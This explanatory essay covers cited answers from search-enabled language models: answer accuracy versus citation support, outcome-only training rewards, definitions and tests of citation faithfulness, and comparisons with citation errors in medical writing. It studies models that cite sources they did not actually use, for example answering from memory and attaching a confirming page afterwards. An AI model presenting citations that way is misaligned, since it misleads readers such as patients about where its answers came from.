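# When answer accuracy improves while citation support gets worse

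## How cited answers are produced, trained and scored

Language models that look things up usually answer with citations, which are links or reference marks showing the source of each statement. The answer and its citations can be wrong independently of each other. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user asks for the capital of Germany, and the model answers "Berlin" and cites two documents. The first states that Berlin is the capital, but the second is about Berlin's night-life and doesn't support the answer. A reader who checks only whether the answer is correct would miss this error.

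Researchers therefore measure answer accuracy and citation support separately. Answer accuracy is the share of questions whose final answer matches the reference answer, which the test's makers recorded as correct. Citation support is whether the cited source backs the statement that carries the citation. One can rise while the other falls. In late 2025 and again in early 2026, the AI company Oumi, working for the New York Times, checked Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries at the top of a results page, on 4,326 searches. Google switched from its Gemini 2 model to Gemini 3 between the two rounds. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the share of Overviews that were correct rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of those correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. In the second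 round, by Oumi's count, only 39% of Overviews were both correct and fully supported.

These figures have limitations. Oumi counted every claim in an Overview, including those not needed to answer the question. It compared each claim only with the fragment of the page that Google's link pointed to, so support elsewhere on the page did not count. Google objected that the question set, SimpleQA, contains errors and does not resemble what people search for. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) reports a newer analysis that found one in nine claims unsupported, compared with one in three in Oumi's count. Comparing two versions of a product also cannot show why support fell, since Google may have changed many things at once.

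Training may be one reason citation support gets worse as answers become more accurate. Many developers train search-enabled models with a reward that depends only on whether the final answer is correct, regardless of what the model cites. This training might make a model's citations less faithful to the reasoning that produced its answers.

### From a question to a cited answer

The simpler way to produce a cited answer is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model is given retrieved passages and answers from them. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark called ALCE around this procedure in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. In their basic set-up, they cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. For each question, a retriever, a program that ranks passages by how well they match a query, picked out the best hundred. The top five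 went into the prompt, the text the model reads before it writes, each with a number and a title. The prompt also held the question, an instruction to answer accurately and cite, and two worked examples. The model then wrote its answer and ended each statement with the numbers of up to three passages.

The model writes those numbers the same way it writes words, by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Nothing in this procedure ensures that a number refers to the passage the model drew on. In some systems, the model writes an answer without citations, and a second retrieval step then looks for a document that fits. This is the simplest form of post-hoc attribution, which means attaching a source to a statement already settled on other grounds.

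RAG usually retrieves once, whereas a search agent can issue its own queries and read the results many times before it answers. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a change from a passive consumer of evidence to a system that decides when, where and how to search. The agents trained in *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) have three tools. One searches the web and returns titles, addresses and snippets, another opens a page and shows the first part of it, and the third finds a keyword in the open page. After each result, the agent writes out some reasoning and chooses its next action. In its last turn, it gives an explanation with citations, followed by the exact answer. One complete attempt is called a rollout. The rollouts that the paper outlines in full run from 21 to 54 rounds, so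 the agent has many pages to choose from when it writes its citations.

### Answers that need no source

A model can also answer from its parametric memory, which is what it learned in training and can state without being shown a document. How well this works depends on the question. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on seven sets of questions without search. The model's answers exactly matched the reference for 41% of the questions in TriviaQA, a collection of trivia, but for only 3% of those in Musique, which require chaining several facts together. Adding retrieved passages to the prompt raised the TriviaQA figure to 59%. Training the model to reason, still without search, achieved most of that gain, reaching 54%.

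ALCE tests this more directly because it also scores the citations. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer a set of ambiguous factual questions from memory, then attached to each statement the best match among the hundred retrieved passages. These answers contained 38.3% of the expected short answers, against 40.4% when the model had read five passages first. The attached passages fully supported 26.7% of the statements, compared with 73.6% when the model had read its sources. On a second set, of "why" and "how" questions from the forum Reddit, the answers from memory were more correct (18.6% against 12.0%) but still less well supported (15.5% against 51.1%). When Gao and colleagues read the outputs, they found that irrelevant passages distracted the model when it was given sources, and that when it answered from memory it often wrote true statements that resembled no passage in the collection.

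A correct answer is weak evidence of whether a statement came from the supplied text or from the model's memory. A developer who rewards correct answers will reward answers from either source.

### Training on the final answer

In reinforcement learning a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more probable. The score in most work on search agents is an outcome reward, a training reward that depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Jin and colleagues used about the simplest one possible:

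$$r(x, y) = \text{EM}(a_{\text{pred}}, a_{\text{gold}})$$

Here *x* is the question, *y* is the whole rollout, and EM stands for exact match. The program extracts the final answer from the rollout and compares it with the reference answer. The reward is 1 if the two strings match and 0 otherwise. Nothing else in the rollout (the reasoning, the queries, the retrieved pages) affects the reward.

Jin and colleagues instruct the Search-R1 model to reason between one pair of markers whenever it gets new information and to put its answer between another. The model may also write a search query between a third pair. The system runs each query on a copy of Wikipedia and inserts the top three passages into the rollout. Since the model did not write those passages, Jin and colleagues leave them out of the training update. They also instruct the model to give only the answer, "without detailed illustrations",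 so Search-R1 produces no citations. With the 7-billion-parameter model, Search-R1 reached an average answer accuracy of 43%, compared with 30% for ordinary RAG using the same retriever.

Other teams use slightly different rewards; *ReSearch* (2025), for example, gives partial credit for overlapping words and checks that the output has the right format. Agents that write citations can also be trained with this kind of reward, which doesn't check whether the cited pages support the answer. Zhang and colleagues print a rollout that shows this. The question gives a long chain of clues about a Canadian city, a hospital, a bus depot and a highway, and asks who took over a certain scenic road in the early 1970s. The agent has found an article on the road. It considers whether the city might be Ottawa (it is Kingston) but doesn't pursue this, notes in its reasoning that it still needs a citation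 for the transfer, and cites the article. Its answer, the St. Lawrence Parks Commission, is correct, and the article supports it. The outcome reward is 1, and it would have been the same if the agent had cited a page about Ottawa.

The reward still has to become a change in the model. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for mathematics. The model makes a group of *G* rollouts for the same question. Each rollout then gets an advantage, a number for how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group:

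$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the group has eight rollouts, the number Zhang and colleagues use, and two of them reach the right answer. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct rollout has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.43, or about −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the two correct rollouts and lowers it for the other six. A cap on the size of each step keeps the change gradual, and many versions add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. If all eight rollouts are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group's rewards.

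*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. If one rollout in eight is correct instead of two, the correct rollout's advantage rises to 2.65.

Under an outcome reward, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, as described in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *ReMaRL* (2026) keeps that rule and adapts the formula to models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The rule also covers the tokens in a cited web address. If one of the two correct rollouts cites a page that proves its answer and the other cites a page about night-life, both citations get 1.73. The formula itself does not distinguish between them, and experiments are needed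 to show how this affects citations over thousands of updates.

Jin and colleagues ran most of their search-agent tests with an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, in which a second network estimates the expected reward at each token, so the advantage can differ from one token to the next. The reward still depends only on the final answer. They also tried GRPO, which learned faster but became unstable in long runs.

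### Scoring the citations

Outcome rewards need only a reference answer, but scoring citations requires a way to decide whether a passage supports a statement. Researchers use an entailment check, an automatic test of whether one text implies another. The checker is a language model that takes the passage and the statement and returns 1 if the statement follows from the passage and 0 otherwise. Gao and colleagues used an 11-billion-parameter checker called TRUE and defined two scores based on its output.

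An answer's citation recall is the average score of its statements. A statement scores 1 if it has at least one citation and its cited passages, when joined, entail it, and 0 otherwise.

For citation precision, each citation scores 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if its passage alone does not entail the statement but the statement's other citations together do. An answer's precision is the average score of its citations.

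An invented answer about Berlin illustrates this. Passage A is an encyclopedia entry that describes Berlin as Germany's capital and largest city. Passage B is about nightlife. Passage C covers parliament's 1991 vote to leave Bonn, and passage D covers the move in 1999.

| Statement | Cites | Recall | Precision of each citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin is the capital of Germany. | A | 1 | A: 1 |
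| Parliament voted in 1991 to leave Bonn for Berlin and moved in 1999. | C, D | 1 | C: 1, D: 1 |
| Berlin is also Germany's largest city. | A, B | 1 | A: 1, B: 0 |
| West Germany had its capital in Bonn. | B | 0 | B: 0 |

Three of the four statements are supported, so recall is 75%. Four of the six citations count, so precision is 67%. In the second row, the statement needs both passages, so both citations count. In the third row, passage A supports the statement by itself and B is irrelevant. All four statements are true, so a grader who checked only correctness would find no fault with the answer.

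Under these definitions, a statement with no citation lowers recall but doesn't affect precision, so a model can keep its precision high by citing less. A false statement gets full marks if the cited page makes the same false claim. Neither score measures citation faithfulness, which also requires that the source influenced the model's statement.

The checker, TRUE, makes mistakes too. It agreed with human judgments 85.1% of the time on recall and 77.6% on precision, where it could not recognise partial support. Its average scores were close to the human ones, except when Gao and colleagues sampled four answers per question and kept the one with the best automatic recall. The automatic score then rose from 75.3 to 83.9, while the human score rose from 74.7 to 79.3, just over half as much.

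ALCE's scores for ChatGPT and GPT-4 are out of date, but its formulas are still used. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) applies them to Llama-3.1-70B, which reached 61.4% recall and 58.1% precision. The checker has changed more, since many researchers now use a general-purpose language model with written instructions. *Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a judge alongside TRUE. Zhang and colleagues use DeepSeek-v3.2, which agreed with human reviewers on 95.1% of 164 support judgments, though these came from only ten rollouts. They also give the judge all the cited pages together, up to twenty, so a citation on the wrong sentence can pass when ALCE would have caught it.

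Scores from different checks are hard to compare, even on the same outputs. Zhou and colleagues tested how often Search-R1's last stretch of reasoning backed its final answer. The rate was 81% when they searched the reasoning for the answer's words and 58% when they used TRUE.

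## A correct answer, a supporting source and a source that was used

Answer accuracy is whether a model's answer is correct, which a grader can check against the reference answer. Citation support is whether the cited page supports the answer, which a reader can check by opening the page. Citation faithfulness is whether the model used the page, which neither the grader nor the reader can tell from the text.

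Suppose a model has retrieved documents in its prompt and writes a statement *s* that cites one of them, *a*. Answer accuracy is whether the answer is correct, regardless of the documents. Citation support depends only on whether *a* backs *s*, even if the model didn't use *a* to write it. Researchers also call citation support "citation correctness" or, confusingly, "answer faithfulness".

Citation faithfulness adds a causal requirement. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, the published version of the paper with the Berlin example, count a citation as faithful if it meets three conditions:

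1. The document *a* is one of the retrieved documents in *A*.
2. It supports the claim underlying *s*.
3. It causally affected that claim.

The conditions refer to the underlying claim because a model may attach a citation to a single word. In one example from Wallat and colleagues, the cited word is "tallest", and the claim is that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world. In the preprint, they had applied the conditions to the statement itself, so a document could seem to support "tallest" without mentioning penguins.

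Since a faithful citation must also be a supported one, a model's share of faithful citations can't exceed its share of supported ones.

### Four citations for one answer

Wallat and colleagues illustrate the combinations with four ways of answering "Berlin" when a user asks for the capital of Germany. The table adds an explanation of how the model might have reached each answer.

| How the model got "Berlin" | What the cited document states | Support | Influence |
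|---|---|---|---|
| It read the cited document | Berlin is the capital | Yes | Yes |
| It inferred the answer from the cited document | Bonn is no longer the capital | No | Yes |
| It remembered | Berlin is the capital | Yes | No |
| It remembered | Bonn is the capital | No | No |

The answer is correct every time, but only the citation in the top row is faithful. The model that remembered Berlin and cited a document confirming it produced the same text as the model that read the document, so a reader can't tell them apart. The model that inferred Berlin from a document about Bonn cited the source it used, but the citation is unfaithful because the document doesn't contain the claim. A high rate of unfaithful citations can therefore mean that the cited sources don't support the answers, that the model didn't use them, or both.

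A wrong answer can have a faithful citation. If a retrieved document wrongly names Bonn as the capital, and the model repeats the error and cites the document, the citation meets all three conditions.

Causal influence is hard to observe, so Wallat and colleagues propose two further conditions that researchers can test. Any faithful citation should meet both:

- If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either change its statement or reach the statement in another way, such as from a different document or from memory.
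- If someone adds irrelevant documents and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too.

The condition about altered information is difficult to use. If the statement doesn't change, the model may have ignored the document, or it may have used the document the first time and something else the second time. Wallat and colleagues judged that existing techniques could not examine a model's internal processes well enough to tell which had happened, and they left this test to others. Their own experiment used the condition about irrelevant documents, which requires only the model's outputs.

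However, that condition doesn't strictly follow from the three-part definition. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) gives an example in which a model correctly names Heath Ledger as the Joker and cites an article on Ledger. After the experimenters paste four matching words into a cartoon's plot summary, the model cites the summary instead. The original citation may still have been faithful, since the model may well have taken the name from the article. The test shows that the model's way of choosing citations doesn't reliably follow its use of sources.

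*How Do LLMs Cite?* (Van Dort and Heuss, 2026) uses a stricter definition that rules out such luck. Under it, a model should cite a document only if its internal computation used that document to construct the answer. The paper reports signs that, in the small open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the process that determines whether to cite can run in parallel with the one that produces the answer. A citation from such a model could meet all three of Wallat and colleagues' conditions by coincidence.

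### Corroborative and contributive attribution

Researchers had separated support from influence before anyone applied the distinction to search agents. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, pointed out that two research communities used the word "attribution" for different tasks. Citation researchers looked for sources that back up a model's output, which Worledge and colleagues call corroborative attribution. Training-data researchers looked for the documents that led the model to produce it, which they call contributive attribution. Usage still varies. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) uses "attribution" for whether an output can be traced to sources, even if it contains no citations, and treats citation correctness separately.

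With *s* for the statement and *a* for the source, as above, the two definitions are:

$$v_{\text{corr}}(s, a) \in \{0, 1\} \qquad\qquad v^{M}_{\text{cont}}(s, a) \in [0, 1]$$

The corroborative score is 1 if the source corroborates the statement. This can mean that the source contains the same words, or that the statement paraphrases the source or logically follows from it. The score does not depend on the model, *M*, so the same sources would corroborate the same sentence if another model had written it.

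The contributive score depends on the model because it measures how important the source was to that model's output. Worledge and colleagues define it by comparison with a model trained without the source. In their example, a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers. If the model trained without a certain document would have answered "At least 3,000 kilometers", the document contributed, because the original answer does not follow from that one. If it would have answered "3,475,000 meters", the document did not contribute, because only the wording differs.

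This definition covers training documents. In an appendix, Worledge and colleagues extend it to documents in the prompt by comparing what the model wrote with what it would have written if the document had not been in the prompt. A citation is then faithful if its source is a document in the prompt that is both corroborative and contributive.

A statement from memory also has contributive sources, but they are in the training data. Suppose a model learned Germany's capital from an encyclopedia page, and a retriever then puts the same page in its prompt. If the model answers from memory and cites the page, the citation is unfaithful because the copy in the prompt had no effect on the answer, even though the model's knowledge came from that page. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) describes this ambiguity in the word "contribute", which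 can refer to the text of a passage or to the knowledge it carries.

### Two passages with the same fact

Suppose two retrieved passages name Berlin as Germany's capital and the model has no memory of the fact. It answers "Berlin" and cites one of them. If an experimenter deletes either passage, the model can still answer from the other. A test that deletes one passage at a time would therefore show no influence from either, although the model could not have answered if both had been deleted. Philosophers call this overdetermination, where an effect has two or more causes and each would have been enough alone.

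Real documents often state the same fact in more than one place. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, looked for repeated facts in the long PDFs of the MMLongBench-Doc benchmark. In 19.5% of the test questions, a required fact also appeared outside the location the benchmark lists as evidence. One question asks what share of voters saw "more mudslinging than in past elections". The benchmark lists a chart on page 7 as the evidence, but the figure of 92% also appears in that page's text and in both a chart and a sentence on page 34.

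Yuan and colleagues then took questions that a model had answered correctly and that relied on facts repeated in the document, and masked parts of the document. When they masked only the listed location, GPT-6.1 Sol still answered 94% correctly. When they masked every location they had found, it answered 53% correctly. Across four models, between 41% and 56% of the answers stayed correct after the first masking but not after the second. These figures come from only 25 to 32 questions per model, but the gap is large for all four.

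Deleting every copy of a fact shows whether the answer depends on that fact. As Yuan and colleagues point out, it doesn't show which copy the model used, so it can't settle whether the faithful citation is to page 7 or page 34. An experimenter could instead change one copy so that the two disagree. This would show which copy the model uses when they conflict, but the model might not have relied on that copy when they agreed.

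Methods that score each passage's influence have the same difficulty. *ContextCite (2024)* estimates influence from many random deletions. It assumes that the effects of the passages add up, and predicts that this assumption will fail when many sources contain the same information. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models (2026)* reports that existing methods can split the credit between near-identical passages, and that repetition can also inflate a fact's total credit. Its method, RISE, gives a passage credit only for what the rest of the prompt doesn't supply. This is useful for finding unique evidence, but it would lower the score of a sound citation merely because a second page contained the same information.

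A looser rule counts a passage as influential if it belongs to a smallest set of passages whose removal would change the answer. In the Berlin example, that set is the two passages that name the capital, so both count and a passage about nightlife does not. However, the rule also counts a passage that the model ignored if that passage could have led it to the same answer. For many readers this is harmless, because either passage would let them check the claim. It matters if one passage is from an official record and the other is from an unreliable website that copied it.

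### Facts that the author already knew

Scholars often know a fact before they look up a reference for it. Their citation is then unfaithful under the three conditions, because the source did not cause the claim. Khan and Bhuyan describe a citation as "a promise about provenance", and in that sense the scholar has broken a promise. But few people would call this dishonest, because academic readers expect a reference to support the claim, not to record how the author first learned of it.

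Whether the source affected the published claim depends largely on what the scholar would have done if it had contradicted the sentence. A careful scholar would have corrected the sentence, so the claim passed a check that could have changed it. A careless scholar would have kept looking until some source agreed, so no individual source could have changed anything.

A source can shape an answer even if a system finds it after writing the answer. Worledge and colleagues describe a system called RARR that finds sources for a finished answer and then edits the parts that conflict with them. Wallat and colleagues regard citations as "unfaithful to the model by design" if a system writes an answer first and searches for support later. This is true if the system leaves the answer unchanged after the search.

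A model can also have both the fact in memory and the passage in its prompt. Suppose it answers "Berlin" when given passages that name Berlin. It would have given the same answer without any passages, but would have answered "Bonn" if they had all named Bonn. Deleting the passages leaves the answer unchanged, which suggests they had no influence, but altering them changes it, which suggests they had a great deal.

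Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, found that this is the usual case for a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. They replaced a value in the retrieved passages with a false one and checked whether the model's answer followed. For 220 claims, the model could produce the original value without the passages, yet it switched to the false value in 191 of them (87%). A test that deleted the passages would have classed all 220 claims as not depending on them.

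Trinh and colleagues show that the same problem affects influence scores. They compared how four scoring methods ranked the passages in a prompt before and after training a model on some of the material. If a method measured only whether a passage supports a correct answer, its ranking should have stayed the same. With the Llama 3 8B model, agreement between the two rankings was between 0.36 and 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement. A low influence score can therefore mean that a passage is irrelevant or that the model already knew its contents.

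The table below compares the possible tests. In each row the model answers "Berlin" and cites passage P, which names Berlin as the capital.

| Situation | Delete P | Delete every passage naming Berlin | Make every such passage name Bonn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only P has the fact, and the model doesn't know it | Answer changes | Answer changes | Answer changes |
| Another passage also has the fact, and the model doesn't know it | No change | Answer changes | Answer changes |
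| The model knows the fact but would defer to the passages | No change | No change | Answer changes |
| The model knows the fact and would stick to it | No change | No change | No change |

If these four situations were equally common, an experimenter who deleted P would report that 75% of the citations lacked influence. For the same model, one who deleted every supporting passage would report 50%, and one who altered them all would report 25%. A reported rate of unfaithful citations is therefore meaningful only with a description of the test that produced it.

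Altering the passages is the best of these tests for the scholar's case, because it shows whether the source could have corrected the claim. But Abbas and colleagues note that a model might use a passage and still not adopt a false value edited into it, for example if that value is implausible. Their test would then wrongly indicate that the claim came from memory.

### Whether support is enough

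These difficulties matter less if readers don't need faithful citations in the first place. The argument that support is enough has three premises:

1. A reader uses a citation to decide whether to believe a statement.
2. That decision should depend on the evidence for the statement, and how the model arrived at the statement is not part of the evidence.
3. A reliable page that supports the statement is good evidence for it, however the model found the page.

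If the answer is correct, the source supports it and the model used that source, the citation gives the reader everything they need. But two models could write the same sentence and cite the same page, one after reading the page and the other from memory. A reader who opens the page will find the same words in both cases, so they can't tell which model read it.

Worledge and colleagues accept much of this argument. They say that question answering and fact checking need only corroborative attribution, and that a few good sources are enough for a question. For fact checking, they also require the collection of sources to be current, trustworthy and free of contradictions, and an open web search doesn't meet that standard.

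On a practical level, if influence doesn't matter, developers can attach citations in whichever way gives the best support. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared methods that write citations along with the answer against methods that add or check them afterwards. Human reviewers judged that the evidence backed every claim in 78% of the outputs with later citations and 69% of those with immediate ones. On the ALCE benchmark, the most elaborate later-citation method found 75% of the expected sources, against 37% for its immediate-citation counterpart. Immediate citation had a better citation score on the fact-verification set FEVER, 94% against 75%, but found far fewer of the sources. Saxena and colleagues recommend later citation as the first choice for high-stakes uses such as healthcare and law, though they did not measure influence.

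Wallat and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about the same fields. They argue that medical and legal documents are too complex for a simple check of whether they support an answer, and that users should be able to judge an answer by the credibility of the sources behind it. Van Dort and Heuss give the example of someone asking a medical system about drug interactions. The system recalls an answer from its training and cites a document that happens to confirm it. A pharmacist could read and judge the document, but a patient may only notice that the answer has a respectable source.

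This is an objection to the first premise, since the patient uses the citation as a sign of where the answer came from. It is uncertain how often this misleads people. Earlier research found that even misleading explanations can increase users' trust, but Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown the same effect for misleading citations.

Some people use citations for more than deciding what to believe. Worledge and colleagues describe a lawyer who uses a model to draft a rental contract. Corroborative sources help the lawyer check that the contract follows local law, but the lawyer needs contributive sources to find out whether the model borrowed clauses from another state's contracts. A developer who wants to remove the cause of a false answer needs both.

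The reply to the second and third premises is about how the page was chosen. Abbas and colleagues observe that if a model picks a citation after it has settled on an answer, the two agree "by construction", and they conclude that such a source does not help confirm the answer. Similarly, if a patient consults five doctors and mentions only the one who agreed with them, that doctor's opinion is genuine, but it is weaker evidence than it would be if the patient had seen only that doctor.

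Some hypothetical numbers show how much less. Suppose that any one passage has a 10% chance of seeming to support a false claim, either because the passage is mistaken or because it is easy to misread. Suppose also that a true claim finds support 95% of the time. If someone chooses one passage before knowing what it says, and it supports the claim, the likelihood ratio is:

$$\frac{0.95}{0.10} = 9.5$$

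True claims are therefore 9.5 times as likely to have support as false ones. A reader who began with even odds should be about 90% confident in a claim that has support.

Now suppose the model has five passages and cites whichever one agrees. If the passages are independent, the chance that at least one of them seems to support a false claim is:

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41$$

The likelihood ratio falls to 0.95/0.41, or about 2.3, and the reader should be only 70% confident. The effect grows with the number of passages:

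| Passages to choose from | Chance that a false claim finds support | Likelihood ratio | Confidence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9.5 | 90% |
| 5 | 41% | 2.3 | 70% |
| 10 | 65% | 1.5 | 59% |
| 20 | 88% | 1.1 | 52% |

A true claim is also more likely to have support when there are more passages, but this makes little difference. Even if every true claim had a supporting passage, the ratio for five passages would be only 2.4. When a search agent has read dozens of pages, one page that supports a claim could be almost no evidence that the claim is true.

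The result depends heavily on the 10% figure. If a passage has only a 1% chance of seeming to support a false claim, the ratio for five passages is about 19, which is still strong evidence. The chance may be this low for simple facts in reliable reference works, and a reader who checks the passage closely will lower it further. The result also depends on the assumption of independence. If the five passages are copies of one another, they are all right or all wrong, and choosing among them doesn't weaken the evidence. Abbas and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they say that a source picked in this way lacks confirmatory power, because it still has some, and sometimes not much less than it would otherwise.

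The calculation also compares a picked passage with one chosen in advance, not an unused passage with a used one. If a model accurately copies a claim from a passage, the two must agree, so their agreement adds no evidence that the claim is true. The claim is as reliable as the passage, so if such passages are right nine times out of ten, the copied claims are too.

For a claim from memory, the reader must also consider how good the model's memory is. If it is right half the time on such questions, a supporting page picked from five raises the probability that the claim is correct to 70%, as in the table. If it is right 90% of the time, the same page raises the probability to about 95%, which is higher than for the copied claim. So a claim with an unfaithful citation isn't always less reliable. But while readers can judge the page, they usually know little about the model's memory, and if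 they take the citation as faithful, they won't realise that memory was involved.

The second premise is false as stated, because how the model arrived at the statement and chose the page affects how much the page should count as evidence. A weaker version of the argument still holds, in which support is enough if the sources are reliable and the reader checks that the page plainly states the claim.

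Wallat and colleagues propose that a model should leave out the citation when it answers from memory, or name "model memory" as the source. A statement without a supporting passage lowers ALCE's citation recall, so training for recall would discourage this honesty about sources. A system could instead label the statement as recalled and attach a supporting page found afterwards. The statement would keep its full recall score, and the reader would know how the page was chosen.

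## Citation errors in scientific writing

Scientists also cite sources that don't support their claims, and other researchers have been counting these errors since the 1980s. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 such studies, which had compared 32,074 quotations in medical writing with their sources. In this field, a "quotation" is any claim with a reference, even if it doesn't repeat the source's words. A quotation error is a reference that doesn't support the claim. Misspelled names and wrong page numbers don't count.

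Baethge and Jergas estimate that 16.9% of quotations contain an error (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%). The rate is 8.0% for major errors (6.4% to 10.0%), where the source does not back the claim at all, and 7.8% for minor errors (5.7% to 10.5%). In one major error, the sources cited for the claim that immediate memory span is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, never mentioned the syndrome. One minor error was writing "42 patients" when the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The total also includes secondary quotations (5.3%), where an author cites, for example, a review instead of the study that produced the finding. The separate rates don't add up to the total because they come from different sets of studies.

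Results vary widely between studies. Baethge and Jergas calculate that a new study of the same kind could find an error rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. Prestigious journals had only slightly fewer errors.

The rate has not clearly changed since the 1980s. The estimated trend in log odds is close to zero, at −0.002 a year, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.02. Over twenty years, that interval means a starting rate of 20% could have fallen to about 12% or risen to about 27%, so a slow improvement remains possible.

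### Why the estimates differ

Ten years earlier, the same two researchers had published a much higher figure in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), estimating a total error rate of 25.4% and a major error rate of 11.9%. Mogull (2017) recalculated the total as 14.5% in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*.

| | Studies | Rate mostly per | Secondary quotations | Total errors | Major errors |
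|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jergas and Baethge, 2015 | 28 | Reference | Included if the original study did | 25.4% | 11.9% |
| Mogull, 2017 | 15 | Quotation | Excluded where possible | 14.5% | 9.4% |
| Baethge and Jergas, 2025 | 46 | Quotation | Included if the original study did | 16.9% | 8.0% |

Most of the difference comes from the denominator. An author may cite one reference for several claims, so a paper has more quotations than references. Many of the original studies divided the number of wrong quotations by the number of references and reported the result as a percentage. The 15 studies Mogull reviewed had found 804 errors among 3,337 references, a ratio of 0.241. Most had not reported how many quotations they covered, so Mogull estimated the total from four samples that did, which averaged 1.66 quotations per reference. This gave an estimated 5,535 quotations and an error rate of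 14.5%.

Baethge and Jergas made a similar adjustment in 2025. When they applied it to the 28 studies from their earlier review, the total error rate fell from 25.4% to 17.0%. The drop came from the adjustment rather than from authors citing more carefully.

The definition of an error matters less. In the 2015 review, leaving out secondary quotations lowered the total error rate from 25.4% to 21.5%. Mogull counted them separately (10.4% of quotations) because a claim cited to a review may still match the original study.

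But the adjusted figures may be too low. The adjustment assumes that researchers looked for errors in every quotation of each reference, and some did not. In an ophthalmology study, researchers checked only the first quotation of each of 200 references and found 50 errors, a rate of 25%. Mogull's method multiplies the denominator by 1.66, which lowers the rate to 15.1%. In the 2025 review, studies with an adjusted denominator averaged 12.7%, compared with 21.5% for those that needed no adjustment. Baethge and Jergas think their total is more likely to be too low than too high. A range of 15% to 25% fits the evidence better than any single figure.

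Counts of major errors are more reliable than counts of minor ones. In the one study that reported agreement between raters separately for each type, agreement on minor errors was low, at 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Estimates of the major error rate also vary less, from 8% to 12%.

All of these studies measured citation support. The raters compared each claim with its source but could not tell whether the author had read the source, so a correct reference to an unread paper passed.

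### Copied references

A misprint can show where an author got a reference. If two papers give the same wrong page number for a third paper, the later one probably copied the reference from the earlier one. In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury used repeated misprints to estimate how many scientists read the papers they cite. Their main example was a 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless, which had about 4,300 citations. Of these, 196 contained a misprint in the volume, page or year, but only 45 of the misprints were distinct. One wrong page number appeared 78 times.

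Each distinct misprint had one originator, and everyone else who made it was a copyist. With *T* for all misprinted citations and *D* for the distinct misprints, the average misprint was copied this many times:

$$n_p = \frac{T - D}{D} = \frac{196 - 45}{45} \approx 3.4$$

Copyists don't know that a reference contains a misprint, so they should copy correct references just as often. Each citation that an author took from the original paper would then lead to about 3.4 copies, and the share taken from the original is:

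$$R = \frac{1}{1 + n_p} = \frac{D}{T} \approx 0.23$$

Allowing for new misprints made while copying lowers this to 0.22. In *Theory of citing*, Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011) give results for twelve well-known physics papers. The share of citations taken from the original ranged from 11% to 58%, and they concluded that authors copy about 70% to 90% of citations from other papers' reference lists.

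Critics replied that an author can copy a reference and still have read the paper. Simkin and Roychowdhury argued that this must be rare. They reasoned that before the internet, someone with the paper in hand could copy the details from it as easily as from a reference list, and that someone who tried to find the paper from a misprinted reference would probably have noticed the mistake. They also counted anyone who had consulted a trusted database as a "reader". But in 2011 they conceded that the link between copying and not reading "cannot be rigorously proved", and defended it as the simplest explanation.

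The objection is a good one. A physicist who studied the Kosterlitz–Thouless paper as a student, and ten years later copied its page number from a colleague's reference list, would count as a non-reader. The misprints show where an author got the page number, which may not be where the author got the idea. Simkin and Roychowdhury's *Stochastic modeling of citation slips* describes its estimate as the fraction of citations that authors copied, which is what the method measures.

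The estimate is fairly robust as a measure of copying. Some misprints are easier to make than others, but even if one in fifty people who misprinted the reference had made the same mistake independently, it would have appeared about four times, not 78. Some repeats came from authors who reused their own faulty reference, and correcting for this raises the share of references taken from the original paper from 23% to 29%. The citation database also introduced some misprints. Simkin and Roychowdhury looked up 88 of them in the citing articles and found that 16 of the references were correct there. The largest uncertainty is whether the result applies to ordinary papers, because the method requires famous papers with many misprints, and those are the easiest to cite without opening.

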